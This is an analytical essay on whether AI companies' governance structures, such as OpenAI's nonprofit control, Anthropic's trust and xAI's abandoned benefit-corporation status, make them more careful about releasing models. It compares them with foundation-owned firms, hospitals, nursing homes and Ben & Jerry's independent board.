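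People who have worked at more than one company can see things that published documents leave out. Sharma and Monalisa report in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* that Jacob Coxon, who spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, said on resigning from Anthropic that neither company was acting responsibly. Some of Anthropic's current researchers publicly agreed with parts of what he said. Coxon's complaint was about the race toward more capable AI in general, so it doesn't show how either company handled a particular launch.

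Anthropic's lobbying also complicates its first place in the governance grades. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* criticizes a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated privately. To halt the training of a model, the government would have had to prove an imminent catastrophic risk in a single federal court, and the order would have expired after 45 days. These terms would have made it hard for anyone outside a developer to stop it. Anthropic later said it would rewrite the bill's wording on state laws.

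### How xAI dropped its public benefit status

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, took on a legal duty to the public and then gave it up. Musk's company incorporated in Nevada in March 2023 as a standard for-profit company, according to the Future of Life Institute. A month later it became a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment". The Decoder reported that Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment of whether xAI was meeting this commitment, and a published report.

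xAI ended its status as a Nevada benefit corporation in May 2024, according to state records cited in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. It still called itself one in court that November, when it joined Musk's case against OpenAI, and did so again in May 2025. News of the change came out only in August 2025. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 in a deal that valued xAI at roughly $250 billion.

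xAI was a benefit corporation for about 13 months, and the public didn't learn that it had stopped being one for another 15 months. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which rates AI companies, still listed xAI as a benefit corporation in July 2025.

*AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, an opinion article from Basis Point Insight, calls AI companies' use of the PBC form "ethics-washing". The charge fits xAI better than Anthropic or OpenAI, because xAI is a private company dominated by one person, who can drop its public-benefit duty at will. Anthropic is now a listed company and would have to disclose such a change to its shareholders, and the OpenAI Foundation must warn California's attorney general before it agrees to change OpenAI's mission.

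xAI's failing grade came after it dropped the status, but that is poor evidence that the status had kept it careful. Musk ran the company throughout. The reviewers' main complaints, about gaps in its testing and Grok's production of sexual images of real people, including minors, concern models that xAI released more than a year later.

### ChatGPT and Claude

In October 2023, Helen Toner, then an OpenAI director, directly compared two releases in a paper written with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The paper led to a dispute over her board seat shortly before Altman's dismissal. The three studied how governments and companies can convince others of their intentions regarding AI, and proposed costly signals, which are statements or actions that cause the sender to lose something if it fails to follow through.

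"Decoding Intentions" describes four kinds of costly signals. A government or company can tie its hands with a public commitment, or sink money into something like a testing facility at the start. It can accept installment costs, which it pays later, such as the cost of letting others keep verifying its systems. Or it can pay up front for something that may earn the money back, such as research into models that are easier to understand.

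The paper puts Anthropic's handling of Claude in the third group. Anthropic had a version of its chatbot in 2022 but gave up future revenue by waiting until another company had released something similar. The paper argues that the delay showed Anthropic wanted to avoid the hurried corner-cutting that ChatGPT's launch seemed to have set off among competitors.

In this pair of releases, the company with the stronger formal safeguards launched first. OpenAI already had a profit cap and a controlling nonprofit when it released ChatGPT. Anthropic waited, but it did not announce its trust until six months after Claude's release, so the delay more likely came from the founders' convictions than from the trust. Waiting may also have been a smaller sacrifice than it looks now, because nobody knew before ChatGPT how popular a chatbot would be.

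Anthropic's later record also adds little to the case for the trust. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, summarizes a critic's charge that Anthropic's leaders had given early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. It then released Claude 3 Opus, in March 2024, and further models that it presented as frontier models. If the critic is right, Anthropic was more reluctant to release the leading model before it had a trust than afterward. This doesn't show that the trust made Anthropic less careful, because by 2024 the company had paying customers and much larger investors, and the trust was still years away from choosing most of the board.

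### Founders choose both the structure and the policy

Claude's delay illustrates a problem with every comparison of this kind. People who worry about AI are more likely both to set up an unusual corporate structure and to test a model carefully, so unusual structures and careful testing will tend to go together even if the structure has no effect on the testing.

Suppose there are ten AI companies, five with cautious founders and five with bold ones. Cautious founders delay 60% of their risky launches and bold ones delay 20%. Four of the cautious founders set up a trust, as does one of the bold ones, and the trusts have no effect on anybody. The five companies with trusts will then delay 52% of their risky launches on average:

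(4 × 60% + 1 × 20%) / 5 = 52%

The five companies without trusts will delay 28%. An outsider who compared the two groups would attribute the difference of 24 percentage points to the trusts, although the founders caused all of it.

With enough companies, a researcher could compare cautious founders who had trusts with those who didn't. But only two leading developers are controlled by a mission-bound body, and their structures have little in common. In a paper comparing the two, summarized by Governance Intelligence, governance scholar Jesse Fried and a co-author argue that investors' ability to override Anthropic's insulated directors may make those directors less effective at pursuing safety. If formal insulation mattered most, OpenAI should be the more cautious company, but the institute's experts rated Anthropic higher. Either the founders matter more than the structure, or the ratings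 don't measure caution well.

Leaders can also influence who oversees them. In an interview with Fortune (2026), Fried argued that OpenAI's directors are no more constrained than their predecessors were in 2023, and according to the article, Altman selected the current board. If a chief executive helps choose the directors, their agreement with him about safety gives outsiders little evidence of what they would do if they disagreed. Fried doesn't expect the present directors to do anything drastic soon, but he says a governance structure has to work for decades, under people who haven't been chosen yet.

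### A more informative comparison

A better test would follow one company through a change in control and compare how it released similarly risky models before and after. The founders and culture would stay roughly the same while the structure changed.

Suppose researchers knew how long each company waited between finishing its safety tests and releasing a model. The following averages are invented:

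| | Before October 2025 | After October 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 weeks | 9 weeks | +3 weeks |
| Google DeepMind | 6 weeks | 8 weeks | +2 weeks |

OpenAI's wait before release grew by three weeks after its recapitalization. Google's wait also grew, by two weeks, without any change in its structure, probably because of new laws or more dangerous models that affected both companies. The recapitalization might explain the remaining week of OpenAI's increase.

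A one-week difference would be far too small to prove anything. If each of the four averages came from five releases, and individual waits typically varied by about four weeks, the difference would have to reach roughly seven weeks to be unlikely to arise by chance. Companies don't release major models often enough for this method to detect a small effect.

The comparison would also have to allow for events that affected only one company, such as the Hugging Face break-in. It would have to allow for government orders too, because a delay imposed by the government is not evidence of who controls the company. The Future of Life Institute reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 on national security grounds within days of its release in June 2026, and later applied similar restrictions to an OpenAI model.

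The effects of real changes in control have also been hard to isolate. The recapitalization removed the profit cap and strengthened the Safety and Security Committee at the same time, so each change could mask the other's effect. Anthropic's trust held its first board majority for less than seven weeks. Paul Christiano's appointment to OpenAI's committee in September 2026 is easier to interpret because it changed the committee's votes without changing anybody's finances, but OpenAI paused training for other reasons that same month.

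Records of disagreements over launches would be more useful than waiting times, but companies publish only part of what researchers would need. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released a 244-page report on the model, which it did not intend to offer to the public. Such reports give test results but usually leave out the arguments inside the company. With those arguments, researchers could learn from even two cases in which executives wanted to launch models with similar test results, one before a committee gained the power to stop them and one after.

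The opposite change, new leaders under the same structure, would be just as useful. Suppose someone with weaker convictions succeeded Dario Amodei while the trust kept its four board seats. If Anthropic still held back models that its new chief executive wanted to sell, the founders' caution could no longer explain those decisions.

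## Evidence from mission-bound organizations in other industries

Too few AI companies have changed owners for researchers to learn much by comparing them. Foundations and charities have controlled breweries, drug makers, hospitals and nursing homes for much longer, and researchers have studied what happens when the people who run such organizations don't own them.

### Companies owned by foundations

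In Denmark, foundations control the brewer Carlsberg, the drug maker Novo Nordisk and many smaller companies. Foundation-controlled companies make up about a tenth of Danish private business, according to Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever*. The foundations' boards generally choose their own successors, as the OpenAI Foundation's board does. Economists had expected such companies to perform badly because no outsider can dismiss the people at the top.

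*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared foundation-owned companies in Denmark with Danish companies with other kinds of owners. The foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less, and survived longer. They also scored higher on an index of long-term behavior in finance, investment and employment. Earlier studies of Danish and German companies had found that foundation-owned ones performed no worse financially than others, and perhaps slightly better.

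Steen Thomsen, who led the Danish research, has said that industrial foundations live five times as long as other types of companies. Some of that gap may arise because founders rarely give a failing business to a foundation. Suppose that of 1,000 companies started in the same year, 700 close at an average age of 8 and 300 last an average of 40 years. The founders of 30 of the long-lived companies give them to foundations, which have no effect on how long they last. The foundation-owned companies will still have lived 40 years on average, and the other 970 only about 17. A fair comparison has to start counting from the age at which the founder makes the gift.

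Survival is also an odd measure of success for an AI company with a mission. Thomsen and colleagues define an industrial foundation as a nonprofit whose most important goal is to preserve a business. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, commits the company in some circumstances to stop competing with a rival and help it.

A study of 28 countries comes closer to measuring conduct. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* reports that foundation-owned firms scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher than conventional ones on environmental, social and governance ratings. Those ratings, like the AI safety ratings, depend heavily on what companies disclose. Some of the research on foundation ownership also calls for careful reading, though not dismissal, because its sponsor, the Carlsberg Foundation, has an interest in the results. The foundation describes one such project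 in *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations*.

The legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, doubt that Novo Nordisk's record should reassure anyone about OpenAI. The Novo Nordisk Foundation needs the company's profits to pay for medical research and other good causes, so its interests are much the same as other shareholders'. The trust that controls the American chocolate maker Hershey is in a similar position, because it uses the income to run a school. The OpenAI Foundation's mission, by contrast, may require it to give up profit. But its grants also depend on OpenAI's value, so it may behave more like the Danish foundations than Fried and Reiter's contrast suggests. That would make it a weaker check on a profitable launch.

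Hershey's history also shows that a state official overseeing a controlling charity may put local interests ahead of the charity's financial goals. In 2002, the trustees planned to sell the company to diversify the trust's investments. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop them because a sale could hurt the local community. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated in 2008 that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion in shareholder wealth. California's attorney general could be similarly tempted to protect OpenAI's jobs and taxes.

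The patience that Thomsen and colleagues observed probably applies only partly to AI companies. A company that borrows little and grows from its own profits can wait, whereas Anthropic has committed to hundreds of billions of dollars of spending that it must cover from future sales or new investment. Novo Nordisk also needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a new drug, so its record is weak evidence of what a foundation would do if its company could launch whenever it liked.

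### Hospitals and nursing homes

Health care offers better evidence on safety, because many nonprofit and for-profit providers do the same work and researchers can count deaths. Patients also struggle to judge the quality of their care, much as outsiders struggle to judge how well a lab has tested a model. An owner who wants more profit can therefore do less careful work where few people will notice.

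In 2002, P.J. Devereaux and colleagues combined 15 studies of about 38 million American hospital patients. They found that the risk of death was about 2% higher in for-profit hospitals than in nonprofit ones. If 100 of every 1,000 patients died in nonprofit hospitals, about 102 would die in for-profit ones. But the two kinds of hospital may treat different patients in different places, so ownership may not explain the gap.

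Hospitals that change ownership provide a better test, since the building, the neighborhood and many of the staff stay the same. Gabriel Picone, Shin-Yi Chou and Frank Sloan reported in 2002 that patient death rates rose in the first year or two after a hospital became for-profit, while staffing fell and profits rose sharply. The harm was much smaller in later years. They found no similar decline in quality when hospitals stopped being for-profit.

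Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha got a different result in 2014 when they compared 237 hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar hospitals that did not. Profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converting hospitals and 0.4 points at the others, but the researchers found no significant difference in how death rates changed. The two studies cover different decades, and by the mid-2000s the US government was publishing data on hospital quality, which may have made cuts harder to hide.

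In a 2008 study, David Grabowski and David Stevenson followed American nursing homes before and after they changed ownership. Homes that became for-profit got worse and homes that became nonprofit got better, but both trends had begun before the change. The researchers concluded that the conversions themselves had little effect. A comparison of OpenAI before and after its recapitalization could mistake an earlier trend for an effect of the new structure, because the company had been growing more commercial for years.

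The largest effect comes from a study of private equity firms, which buy companies with investors' money and usually aim to sell them within several years. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2024), Atul Gupta and colleagues found that private equity ownership of nursing homes raised deaths among short-stay patients by about 11%. The homes also cut nursing staff and complied less with care standards. Because these homes admitted healthier patients, comparing death rates directly would have made them look safer than they were. The researchers instead compared patients who lived close to a home owned by private equity with similar patients who lived farther away, since people tend to choose a home nearby.

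Since private equity firms mostly buy nursing homes that are already for-profit, the study is better evidence about how strongly owners want profit than about nonprofit control. That makes it relevant to OpenAI's profit cap. OpenAI removed this limit on investors' returns but left a nonprofit in control, so its investors gained a stronger interest in profit without the power that a private equity firm has over a nursing home.

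A nonprofit can also pursue revenue when it has no investors and its directors have no shares to protect. Mark Duggan studied a California program that paid hospitals more if they treated many poor patients. He reported in 2000 that private nonprofit hospitals responded to the payments as strongly as for-profit ones did, and that the extra spending had not improved poor patients' health.

Together, these studies suggest that strong profit incentives can harm people when quality is hard to see, and that nonprofit status protects them unevenly. The effect of ownership could be larger or smaller in AI, which differs from health care in its capital needs and competition. Hospitals rarely need tens of billions of dollars from new investors, and a nursing home doesn't lose its market because a competitor opened a month earlier.

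Researchers can also detect an 11% increase in deaths because many nursing home patients die. Suppose careless testing doubles the chance that a new model causes a catastrophe, from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. After 50 releases, a careful company has a 95% chance of having caused no catastrophe, and a careless one has a 90% chance. No study of past disasters could tell the two companies apart.

### Companies that become benefit corporations

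OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), but there is little research on what companies do after they take this legal form. In 2015, J. Haskell Murray checked early benefit corporations in several states and found that fewer than one in ten had published the reports their state laws required. Delaware requires less reporting than many states, since a PBC there only has to report to its shareholders every two years.

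Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon examined the public benefits that publicly traded public benefit corporations had written into their charters. They found most of the wording too vague to restrain directors. OpenAI's rule that safety and security take priority is stricter, but Anthropic has no equivalent rule.

The nonprofit B Lab also certifies companies, regardless of their legal form. Simon Parker and colleagues reported in 2019 that companies' growth slowed briefly after certification, especially at small and young firms. This suggests that a public commitment can slow a company's growth, but it doesn't show that certified companies treated outsiders better.

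### Ben & Jerry's independent board

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and made progressive causes part of the business. By 1999, its stock had lost nearly half its peak value. The consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and, to win the founders' agreement, accepted an independent 11-seat board. Nine of the directors chose their own successors and were responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever kept control of finances and operations and appointed the chief executive, to whom every employee ultimately reported.

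The two sides kept their disagreements private for about 20 years. In 2008, the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The independent directors say they objected that this would hurt the local economy and betray the mission, and that Unilever kept the factory open. The evidence for this is a complaint the directors later filed against Unilever. If their account is right, a mission-bound board changed an important business decision.

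In July 2021, the Ben & Jerry's board decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank, and the company announced that it would not renew the contract of its Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger. The chief executive also promised that the company would stay in Israel under a different arrangement, but the independent directors told NBC that they had not agreed to this. At least six US states then ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. In June 2022, Unilever settled Zinger's lawsuit by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

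The directors sued, and in a settlement that December Unilever agreed to pay $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups. It later promised $2 million a year for at least ten years to support Palestinian almond farmers. The directors sued again in 2024, saying that Unilever had broken the settlement and censored their statements about Gaza. Greenfield resigned the next year. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that the company's independence was gone after more than 20 years.

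Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in December 2025 as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum introduced a nine-year term limit for Ben & Jerry's directors that counted years already served, which forced out the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By January, six of eight directors had left, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

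Federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed most of the directors' lawsuit in August 2026. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) explains that the merger agreement gave the directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over who sat on the board. They could still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue missed payments. Days later, the company announced three new independent directors. Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, that their appointment was improper, and a spokesperson replied that the merger agreement called for it.

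Ben & Jerry's has continued its activism. In Food Processing's *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight* (2026), a spokesperson cites recent campaigns on immigration enforcement and voting rights. But Magnum now has more influence over who decides which causes to support. The founders have discussed moving the company into employee ownership, according to Reuters' *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération*, but Magnum says the company isn't for sale.

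This history is useful to AI companies because it shows how the owner regained control. The independent directors had a contract that was meant to last forever, but they had no power over the staff and, according to Castel, little right to enforce the contract themselves. The OpenAI Foundation is in a stronger position because it appoints the company's directors and a state official can enforce its agreement with California. The directors left more than four years after the dispute began, whereas a disagreement over an AI model might last a few weeks.

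### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter use Ben & Jerry's to argue that independent directors in such arrangements may also do too much, which challenges the usual criticism that they will give in to investors. These "self-appointed mission guardians", they argue, answer to nobody, and a company can't pay them according to how much they benefit society because nobody can measure that benefit. The directors may therefore hurt investors and defeat their own mission at once, a danger Fried and Reiter call "Ben & Jerry's risk".

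Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023, when the directors endangered the company by firing Altman, who returned within days. Several researchers known for their concern about safety later left. Fried and Reiter think the recapitalization did little to reduce the risk, because many AI projects raise safety questions and OpenAI's directors must ignore profit in deciding them. They worry more about future directors than current ones, who know that competitors could pick up any project OpenAI abandoned. Nobody foresaw a fight over the West Bank when Unilever agreed to an independent board for Ben & Jerry's in 2000.

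Fried and Reiter consider Anthropic safer for investors, mainly because a large enough majority of shareholders can change or end its trust. Fried predicted in an interview for *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) that trustees would back off if investors strongly disliked their plans, though he acknowledged that nobody has tested this. Fried and Reiter think investors would be unlikely to remove the trustees if humanity were at risk. Their view assumes that investors would recognize the danger, but the trust matters most when investors fail to recognize it.

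Fried and Reiter also wrote before Anthropic's listing strengthened the founders' position. Trustees may now have more reason to avoid offending the founders than to avoid offending investors.

The case that guardians harm investors is weaker than it first appears. Fried and Reiter note that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value soon after the West Bank announcement, and Gioino puts the loss over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion. But Unilever also published disappointing results that week, and investors later disliked its attempt to buy a health business from the drug maker GSK, so nobody can say how much of the fall the announcement caused. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses.

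The claim that the guardians achieved the opposite of what they wanted is also debatable. Zinger's right to sell the ice cream became permanent, a clear defeat for the directors. But he did not receive the English trademarks, and the directors won money for causes they supported. The departure of researchers may have made OpenAI less careful, but they could still have served its mission to benefit humanity by doing safety work elsewhere.

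The sample is also tiny. Fried and Reiter found only three companies that combined outside investors with guardians whose mission could sharply conflict with profit, and two of them had a public crisis. The record looks less alarming when measured in years. Ben & Jerry's went about 21 years before its crisis, OpenAI has had guardians and investors for nearly eight, and Anthropic has had its trust for about three. Combined, that is two crises in roughly 32 years of operation, or one every 16 years. This rate is very uncertain, and it may be too low for AI companies, where the conflicts are larger and arise faster.

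Some business leaders deny that a mission costs investors money. Bronner, Bronner and Gellert (2026), in *Magnum owns Ben & Jerry's*, argue that Magnum is destroying what made the brand worth buying. If they are right, the independent directors were protecting the owner's investment. This argument is strongest for products that people buy partly for their politics. Some AI customers will pay for a company's reputation for safety, but many will choose the most capable model or the cheapest.

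The most important difference between AI companies and mission-bound companies in other industries is the scale of possible harm. Suppose a board's interference costs investors $20 billion but removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that would do $100 trillion of damage. The expected benefit to the public is $100 billion, five times what the investors lose. An ice cream company's board has no comparable harm to prevent. Fried and Reiter accept that guardians could be valuable at AI companies for this reason, but they doubt that one or two guarded companies can do much good while competitors can build whatever those companies refuse to. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati both started AI companies after leaving OpenAI, and neither gave guardians the power to override investors.
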